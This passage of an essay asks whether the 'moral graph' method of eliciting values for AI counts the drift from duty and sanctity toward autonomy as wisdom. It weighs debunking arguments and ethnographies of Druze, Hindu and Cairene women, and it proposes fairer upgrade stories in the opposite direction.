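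Cofnas attributes the trend to self-interest and empathy. Most people dislike being bullied, so they demand better treatment whenever they have enough power to get it. He thinks early hunter-gatherers overthrew their dominant males and set up fairly equal societies, at least among men. Farming brought hierarchy back, which would make modern liberalism partly a return to an older arrangement. As life becomes safer, people also find it easier to sympathize with others. Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks objective moral truth. He says this doesn't refute Huemer's realism, but it removes an argument for it.

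There may also be less convergence to explain than Huemer supposes. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that values have changed without clearly converging, and that rising wealth explains the changes better than slow moral learning does. The widening gaps in the World Values Survey fit this view, although four decades is short compared with the centuries Huemer has in mind. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* adds that realists would need separate evidence that people converged for the right reasons.

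These replies are enough to block the inference from "liberal values spread" to "liberal values are true". Even if Huemer were right, that would not justify a drift toward Autonomy. A woman can believe in democracy, human equality and the abolition of torture, and still put her parents' needs before her own plans. She is a liberal by Huemer's definition, but she would reject many upgrades from Community to Autonomy.

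Huemer would probably welcome some of those arrows, because he finds the idea that one's own group matters more than outsiders intellectually puzzling and treats it as a bias left by culture or evolution. But plenty of people find loyalty to their own mother no more puzzling than concern for strangers. Kahane, discussing charity to distant children, argues that if evolution explains why people care more about those nearby, it also explains why they care about anyone at all. Explaining where loyalty comes from therefore doesn't show that people should care about everyone equally, since they might just as well conclude that they needn't care about anyone.

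The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell suggest a different role for favorable conditions. As Cofnas summarizes their theory, people evolved to treat outsiders as a danger when disease and scarcity threaten, and to include them more readily when life is secure. Prosperity can then allow moral progress by removing the fear that had narrowed people's concern. (Cofnas objects that this can't explain better treatment of women, whom men never regarded as a dangerous outside group.) A cultural or economic cause of this kind would be no reason to distrust a judgment, and might be a reason to trust it more.

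But the same reasoning can support the other side. Secure Americans may notice the value of choice because they are no longer afraid, or people with salaries and insurance may never learn how much a cousin's loyalty matters. Knowing that security changed their judgment doesn't tell us whether they now recognize more of what matters or less.

### Errors that a new value removes

On Charles Taylor's account, a transition is justified by the error or omission it corrects, so people can judge an upgrade without first tracing its causes. In a hypothetical example, a man expects his wife to ask his permission before she sees a doctor. A television drama makes him uncomfortable about this, and he comes to realize that he had mistaken her fear for respect. The drama has no special moral authority, but it led him to recognize a real mistake that he can describe.

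Kahane's analysis allows this reply. A dubious influence may lead someone to look for reasons, and if the reasons are good and the belief now rests on them, the influence no longer matters. He contrasts this with rationalization, in which the same influence also produces the reasons. The moral graph faces this danger because American culture could make people prefer curiosity and also make it seem obvious to them that discipline was missing something.

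One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a person who still holds the old value could recognize the error. Factual mistakes, such as the villager's belief about fish and desire, usually pass this test, and inconsistencies often do. In an example Hopster borrows, a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat must either find a relevant difference between the two or change his mind about one of them. People can also admit that they had never considered how someone else felt. But if a person simply comes to care more about freedom than duty, there may be no error they would have acknowledged beforehand.

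In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator wrongly thought that achievement had to be exhausting. A strict parent could admit that mistake without giving up discipline. The reversed story, about the curious woman who joins a choir, also corrects an omission. If both stories describe real learning, each value lacked something that the other had, and an arrow in one direction shows only half of what was learned.

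Edelman and colleagues use the rejection of slavery to show that some moral changes have reasons behind them. They argue that a model that records only preferences would represent this rejection as an arbitrary shift, although general moral principles such as universal dignity support it. Their example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a social cause discredits every moral change. Huemer acknowledges that Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation partly to help the Union win the war, but that motive did not make slavery any less unjust.

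But slavery is an unusually easy case, because people can condemn it within any of the three ethics. Slavery violates the rights of individuals and breaks up families, and a believer can add that it degrades people whom God made. Religious authority has been on both sides. Huemer quotes a passage from Exodus that lets an owner go unpunished if a beaten slave gets up after a day or two, but a Christian can reject slavery without reasoning less about God. A move from discipline to curiosity lacks this broad support, so the rejection of slavery gives us little reason to trust that move.

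### If wisdom depends on the person

Defenders of the moral graph could avoid the debunking argument by denying that there is any independent truth about wisdom. Kahane points out that such arguments have force only against people who think values exist independently of human attitudes. If values ultimately come from what people care about, there is no separate truth for culture to have led them away from. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" by what a person considers an improvement, which fits this view fairly well. *Moral Teleology* also defends moral progress without moral realism, and explains the modern forms of that progress by cultural evolution.

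Even if there is no independent truth about values, some causes would discredit an upgrade. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish changes that people would endorse on further reflection from changes caused by outside pressure or manipulation. A participant who approved an upgrade only because GPT-4 had framed it around achievement might withdraw her approval after learning this, and her vote should then count for less.

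This defense limits how widely the graph applies. If an arrow records only what some Americans endorse after reflection, it gives a devout Hindu no reason to regard the move as an improvement. A developer could still use the graph for a chatbot that serves those Americans. To recommend the same values to everyone, the developer would need a further argument, and the debunker could ask whether culture had shaped that argument.

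### When a gain is also a loss

Shweder's view of moral progress is that the three ethics protect different goods, all of them real. *The cultural psychology of morality* (Heasman, 2015) reports on a lecture in which Shweder argued that the liberal ethic of autonomy is no more legitimate than morality based on community. One of his examples was Kiryas Joel, a Jewish community in New York State whose members often have little money of their own but whose institutions are wealthy. Anyone who measured only individual income would see poverty and miss what people there share.

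Shweder concluded more broadly that a society erodes the differences between cultures as it promotes economic equality, and has to accept more inequality to protect those differences. He calls this the equality-difference paradox. He may be wrong about how often the two goals conflict. But if they do, a gain in one brings a real loss in the other, and choosing equality doesn't show that cultural difference was worthless.

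A value upgrade can have the same structure. Suppose a woman leaves a close religious community for a career in a distant city. She learns to make her own decisions, but she loses the neighbors who would have helped raise her children and sat with her when she was ill. She may now understand independence better and mutual obligation less well. Asking whether she "became wiser" requires a single answer about both changes. If there is no common scale for weighing them, even the likelihood example fails, because there may be no fact about whether the move was wiser overall.

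Researchers could reduce the problem by also asking participants what, if anything, the person in each story lost sight of. If secular participants rarely mention a loss and religious participants often do, the disagreement may be about what is valuable rather than how well the person chose. An upgrade that both groups consider free of serious loss would be much better evidence of wisdom.

Pluralism has its own difficulty, because even if every ethic protects something real, people can lose too much by following it. Caste gives people a secure place in a larger order, but it also humiliates many of them. Someone who says only that there are goods on both sides can't explain why abolishing slavery was progress while replacing discipline with curiosity might not be. A pluralist needs some way to compare losses, or at least to identify changes that avoid them. Ruth Chang's idea of a more comprehensive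 value is promising here. A pluralist can be more confident in welcoming an upgrade that keeps the old duties and adds a concern for individual needs than one that simply exchanges duty for choice.

### A graph with no drift

If the coded graph showed no drift, that wouldn't prove the upgrades were wise. People who judged upgrades by flipping coins would, on average, accept half of the moves in each direction and produce no drift. Two biases could also cancel out, for instance if the stories favored Autonomy while a mostly evangelical sample favored Divinity.

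We might even expect a wise crowd to drift. Suppose a system proposes 100 moves in each direction between Autonomy and Community, and 80 of the moves toward Autonomy are real gains, but only 20 of those toward Community are. A crowd with perfect judgment would produce a drift of +0.60. A crowd that showed no drift on the same proposals would have made at least 60 mistakes.

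## What people living by duty and sanctity say about the move to autonomy

People who live by duty or sacred law know things about that life that a secular voter can't learn from a short story. If a move from duty to autonomy corrects a mistake, at least some of them should already feel that something is wrong. Much of the relevant research is about women in patriarchal communities. Developmental psychologists found women who thought men's power over them was unfair, while anthropologists found women who took pride in running a household or obeying God and cared little for equality.

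### What Druze women called unfair

The Druze are a religious minority in the Middle East. In their communities in Israel, fathers and husbands hold most of the authority. In *Dominance, Subordination, and Concepts of Personal Entitlements in Cultural Contexts*, Wainryb and Turiel (1994) first questioned 88 Druze and Jewish males, a younger group averaging about 17 years old and an older one averaging about 34. They described family conflicts in which either a husband or father objected to what his wife, daughter or son was doing, or the wife or child objected to what he was doing.

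The Druze gave men more power over wives and daughters than the Jewish participants did, but both groups often reasoned about what a person is entitled to do. According to Wainryb, Druze of both sexes reasoned differently depending on who objected. When a man objected to his wife's or daughter's choice, they talked about duties and roles and said she should give way. When a wife or daughter objected to a man's choice, they said she shouldn't interfere because the decision was his.

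There was already a good deal of autonomy within Druze families, and the men had most of it. A wife who gained the right to decide for herself would be moving toward Autonomy, but a husband who had always done as he liked might become wiser by moving the other way, toward his duties to his family.

In their second study, Wainryb and Turiel questioned Druze girls and women in three groups, with average ages of about 13, 17 and 38. These participants accepted men's power as legitimate but also considered the arrangement unfair. Wainryb reports that most of them said the man's demands violated the rights of wives and daughters. They also knew that a husband might divorce a wife who refused, and that a woman or girl who defied her husband or father might be thrown out of the house or physically hurt.

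A values card could easily hide this. If a Druze woman told the interviewer that she pays attention to what her husband wants, her card would look like Community. But if she obeys because she is afraid of losing her home, her reason would count as Autonomy under Jensen's manual, because it is about avoiding punishment. A move from that card to one about her own choices would look like a move away from duty, even though she had not been acting out of duty.

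### Complaints that keep the duty

Young people in South India also sometimes supported a wife acting on her own wishes. In *Judgments of personal autonomy and interpersonal responsibility*, Neff (2001) gave 72 Hindu participants in Mysore stories about spouses whose needs conflicted. The participants were in three age groups, averaging about 10, 15 and 20. They more often put autonomy first for husbands and responsibility first for wives. But 58% supported the wife's autonomy when her concerns were relatively important.

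With 72 participants, that figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so it doesn't establish a majority among young people in Mysore. Most of the participants had probably never been married. But the figure suggests that many people who grow up with patriarchal norms will set them aside when a wife has a good enough reason. They were weighing her needs against her duties, which is different from thinking that wise people outgrow duty.

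In *The Culture of Morality* (2002), Turiel argues that people everywhere develop ideas about welfare, justice and rights alongside their understanding of social roles, and use these ideas to judge their own society. He thinks outsiders often mistake a complaint about unfairness for a lack of commitment to the community.

If a woman can object to her father's demands and remain committed to her family, as he says, her complaint doesn't tell us which new value she would prefer in a moral graph. She may think that her father has too much authority, or that he has the right amount and uses it badly. The first complaint leads toward making her own decisions, and the second toward a better version of fatherhood, in which authority comes with an obligation to listen. The second upgrade would stay within Community.

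*Female subordination in the Arab-Israeli community*, a study of adolescents, found this more limited complaint among girls, who wanted to keep the code that protects female honor and chastity but have it demand less of them. The study covered topics such as inheritance, freedom of movement and chastity. Girls opposed social constraints on women significantly more than boys did, but both sexes strongly supported the code.

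Men who benefit from a hierarchy can recognize some of its unfairness. Carr (2021), in *Social Hierarchy as Moral Question*, presented 60 men in rural Lebanon with five everyday situations involving men and women and a sixth involving two men. They firmly supported equality between the two men and gave moral reasons. They also spoke of equality in families, but treated a woman's rights, unlike a man's, as open to change. When they defended inequality at work, they cited social roles or biological differences between the sexes. Some of these men might therefore change their verdict if they changed a factual belief about women, without adopting a new ethic.

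These studies are good evidence that Westerners aren't the only people who want autonomy, but weaker evidence that people want it in place of duty. Wainryb and Turiel, like Neff, asked about conflicts between one person's wishes and another's, and such questions naturally lead people to talk about what each person is entitled to. The same women might have given very different reasons if they had been asked what they had learned from running a wedding or nursing a grandmother.

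### Service and authority in Bhubaneswar

Usha Menon and Shweder also heard complaints when they studied Hindu women in Bhubaneswar, the temple town where Shweder had done his earlier interviews. Their account is a chapter in Shweder's *Welcome to Middle Age!* (1998). The women felt unappreciated and showed it by dragging their feet, complaining loudly and withholding their advice. Menon and Shweder, as Wainryb quotes them, saw the women as "active upholders of a moral order" that Western feminists had largely failed to understand. They didn't consider the women's behavior resistance. The women prized chastity, modesty, self-discipline, delayed gratification and service to the household, and ranked liberty and social equality low.

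Service can lead to authority in ways an outsider may miss. A bride in an extended household starts as a junior wife and may later become a senior wife and then a mother-in-law. According to Menon's *The Auspicious Heart*, these women think a good life means controlling their own activities and influencing other people, playing a central part in what the household produces and shares out, and feeling that their lives are morally coherent. In the town's own model of wellbeing, a woman has little of this as a young adult and most of it in mature adulthood. Menon (2012), in *Withdrawal or second childhood*, calls the three parts of a good life dominance, centrality and coherence.

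A transition story in which a junior wife leaves to pursue her own plans would probably include the obedience she escaped. It would be less likely to include the authority she might have held for decades had she stayed. But Menon's model includes control over one's own activities, so these women want both to serve and to have a kind of control that comes with a position in the family.

Menon's findings also give Turiel's side some support. Young wives are expected to have little wellbeing, and widows and married daughters who have returned to their fathers' homes have no secure role that would provide it. A successful mother-in-law's praise for the system is weak evidence that it is good for these women.

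Not all of the 37 women in Menon's sample fit the model. Some young wives claimed substantial wellbeing, and some mature women denied having it. When Menon averaged the ratings, she left out a perfect score from one junior wife because she thought the woman was defying the senior wives who treated her cruelly. She also left out a very low score from a mother-in-law who was angry with her son's wife. Menon knew these households well and may have been right about both women, but leaving out their scores made the averages fit the model a little better.

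Wainryb objects that Menon and Shweder never say what would count as real resistance. If complaints and slow work don't count, perhaps nothing would. She cites research on women elsewhere who went much further, hoarding money, hiding, running away from marriages or openly defying their families at the risk of being beaten or killed.

Wainryb's argument has the same difficulty. If complaints show that women reject the hierarchy, and silence shows only that they are afraid, then no woman could ever show that she accepts it. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod, whose work with Bedouin women Wainryb cites as evidence of resistance, warns in *The Romance of Resistance* that researchers tend to romanticize resistance when they should use it to find out how power works. When a woman hides money from her husband, it shows where he controls her, but not that she would rather live without a husband's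 authority.

Asking the women about particular changes would be more informative. A junior wife could say whether she wants the senior wives to have less power, to use it more kindly, or to hand it on sooner. Each answer would support a different upgrade, and only the first is clearly a move away from hierarchy.

### Learning to be shy in Cairo

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied women who had chosen a stricter life than their families wanted for them. Mahmood grew up in Pakistan and belonged to its feminist left, which was uncompromisingly secular. In *Politics of Piety* (2005), she explains that she came to doubt whether religious ways of living were necessarily inferior to secular ones, although she still opposed injustices against women.

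Mahmood (2006), in *Feminist Theory, Agency, and the Liberatory Subject*, draws on her fieldwork from 1995 to 1997 in five Cairo mosques where women met to teach each other scripture and pious conduct. Men had traditionally dominated such teaching, so the movement gave women a new public role, but its aim was submission to God's will, which often meant accepting men's authority too. She describes four working women in their thirties who were especially skilled at practicing piety. None came from a devout family, and some had struggled against their relatives to become devout.

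One of them, Amal, was confident and outspoken. She used to think that acting shy would be hypocritical because she didn't feel shy. Then she read a verse in the Quran about a woman who approaches Moses shyly, and concluded that shyness was a good deed she had to create in herself by acting modestly until she came to feel it. Her friend Nama said the same about the veil. At first a woman is embarrassed, and people tell her she looks older and will never find a husband. She wears it because God commands it, and in time she feels uncomfortable without it.

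Mahmood compares this to Aristotle's view that people become brave by doing brave things, much as they learn the lyre by playing it. On this view, a gap between what someone does and what she feels means she is still learning. In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator treats the same gap as a reason to change course, which Amal might call giving up too soon.

Mahmood wants to separate agency, the capacity to act, from resistance. Amal works deliberately and skilfully to become obedient. A reader who assumes that an active, thoughtful woman must be moving toward independence will misunderstand her. But Amal's effort and skill don't show that obedience is good for her. In her *Preface to the 2012 Edition*, Mahmood says she isn't claiming that the movement's program is good or that it promotes equality between the sexes.

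### Preferences shaped by constraint

Philosophers have a general objection to taking such women at their word. People with few options may stop wanting what they can't have, and their contentment then results from their lack of options. Preferences formed this way are called adaptive preferences, and Martha Nussbaum describes the process as a "deformation of desire". Wainryb cites a 1997 report on slavery in Mauritania, where many enslaved people could no longer imagine a society in which everyone was free. Hardly anyone would treat their acceptance as evidence that slavery is acceptable.

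The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh replies that it is patronizing to treat people as victims of false consciousness, and he is right that disagreeing with an outsider isn't evidence of it. Still, the false-consciousness objection has some force in Bhubaneswar, where a woman who leaves her marriage loses the family role on which her wellbeing depends. It has less force against Mahmood's four women, who had jobs and less devout relatives, and some of whom had to fight for the life they chose. Their surroundings weren't neutral, since nearly every neighborhood in Cairo had women giving religious lessons, but they could imagine lives other than a pious one.

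Preferences for autonomy can be adaptive as well. Suppose a woman grows up in a country where employers expect people to move for work. Her relatives live in four cities, and nobody could take her in if she fell ill. She learns to value independence and thinks it absurd for a family council to decide her future. She may be right, but she has also learned to like the only life available to her. Mahmood suggests studying the practices through which people become committed to autonomy, and suspects that some are less reasoned than people assume.

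The two objections aren't always equally strong, though. Wainryb distinguishes between adults who feel social pressure to have cosmetic surgery and small girls whom adults hold down for genital cutting. Culture plays a part in both, but only the second involves physical force. The same distinction applies to value upgrades. An American who decides to put her parents first may lose income and puzzle her friends, whereas a Druze woman who defied her husband in the early 1990s might have lost her home. The Druze woman's stated acceptance of her husband's authority is weaker evidence than the American's stated love of independence, because the opposite answer would have had much worse consequences for her.

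So an analyst deciding how much to trust an endorsement should ask what the person would have lost by giving the other answer. A preference is more convincing if the person still holds it once the alternative is safe and familiar. As with the debunking argument, discounting a constrained preference removes some evidence for duty but adds none for autonomy.

### People who have lived by both

Someone who has lived by one value and then the other can compare them in ways that a reader can't. She knows what a bad year is like under both. She has also lived through the difficulties and losses of changing, which a model may leave out when generating a plausible account of gaining wisdom. John Stuart Mill proposed comparing pleasures in a similar way, by asking people who had known both.

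At least one participant in the moral graph trial had moved from Autonomy to Divinity in her own life, but her card, "Religious Adherence", doesn't mention the change.

In 2000, Jensen published case studies of religious conversion in both directions. Detailed cases can supply the convert's own account of what the old value had missed, which is what a transition story needs most. But a few cases can't show how often people regret converting, and larger samples of converts have a selection problem. In a hypothetical example, 200 people leave a strict church for a secular life. Five years later, 120 are still secular, and 108 of them (90%) say leaving made them wiser. The other 80 have gone back, and only 12 of them say leaving made them wiser. A researcher who recruited only people now living a secular life would report 90% approval, but the figure for everyone who left is 60%. A study of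 people who joined the church and stayed could be just as misleading in the other direction.

Hindsight is harder to correct, because people judge the change using values they gained from it. Nama's discomfort without her veil shows that her training worked, but she would probably feel it whether or not the training had made her wiser. The same is true of a man who has made his own decisions for ten years and now feels stifled when his brothers expect a say in them.

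Interviewing people before they change and again several years later would help, as long as the researchers also find people who later changed back. They should ask whether each person became wiser, but also what they miss and what they now think they got wrong, because particular mistakes are easier to check than a general verdict. If a woman who left a church and a woman who joined one both say they used to confuse fear with faith, their agreement is better evidence than either woman's satisfaction with her life now.

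People who live by both outlooks at once can compare them with less reliance on hindsight. Abu Reesh (2026) finds that Druze women have advanced significantly in education and professional work, while expectations about family honor, marriage and housework persist. A Druze lawyer who makes her own decisions at the office and defers to her father on Fridays, for example, can say what each arrangement gives her now. She would judge a story about leaving duty for autonomy better than most people in a general American sample. But she may not be able to speak freely, so researchers would have to keep her answers private from her family.

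### Two upgrades in the other direction

For a fair comparison with stories about autonomy, someone has to write good stories about duty and sanctity. The table shows two constructed upgrades. In both, every line on the earlier card belongs to Autonomy, and every line on the later card belongs to Community or Divinity.

| Context | Earlier card | Later card |
|---|---|---|
| When a family has lost the person who held it together | **Leaving people to choose**: what each person wants; decisions that are none of my business; signs that I am imposing | **Taking the eldest's place**: quarrels that only the eldest has the standing to end; what I owe the younger ones as their elder; customs that keep us one family |
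| When a believer prays only in times of need | **Prayer that helps me**: moments when prayer calms me; practices that suit my life; freedom to stop when it feels empty | **Keeping the appointed hours**: what God has commanded for this hour; washing and standing as one should before God; the duty to pray when I feel nothing |

In the first story, a woman's mother dies, and her two younger brothers quarrel over the house and stop speaking. She stays out of it because she respects their right to work it out themselves. Two years later, the more stubborn brother has moved in. An aunt tells her that both men have been waiting for her to decide, because each would be ashamed to give way to the other but not to her. At the new year's meal, she takes her mother's chair and settles the dispute.

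She could have recognized her mistake while she still held the earlier value. She thought that staying out left both brothers free, when it let one of them win. But the story also has to show a good that belongs to the family as a whole, which now has someone who can speak for it and whom the others will follow. Otherwise duty would be only a better way of protecting each brother's choices. A fair version would mention that she turns down a job abroad that she wanted and that one brother still resents her. It would also make clear that she could have refused without losing her home or her income, so that a reader can tell she acted out of wisdom and didn't just give in.

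The second story is about a Muslim man who prays when he is anxious and forgets to when life goes well. A friend asks him whether he worships God or uses him. He starts getting up for the dawn prayer, feels nothing, and thinks he is a fraud. An older man at the mosque tells him to keep praying at dawn and wait for the feeling to come. A year later he gets up every morning, though he has the feeling only on some days.

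A model could easily spoil this story by making him calmer, healthier or better at his job. Prayer would then be justified by its benefits to him, which is the idea he had outgrown. In a fair version, he gains by standing before God because God is owed it, even though he is short of sleep and his wife resents the alarm. His earlier mistake was to say he worshipped God while consulting only his own needs, an inconsistency he could have admitted at the time.

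A secular participant can judge whether the man in the story, given what he believes, understands his faith better than before, even if she doesn't agree that people owe God anything. Devout Muslims should check that the story describes prayer as they know it, and people who have given up the practice should check that it doesn't hide the downsides. The story would also need a counterpart that runs the opposite way, in which a man who has kept every prayer time for 20 years out of habit misses one, and that afternoon prays honestly for the first time.
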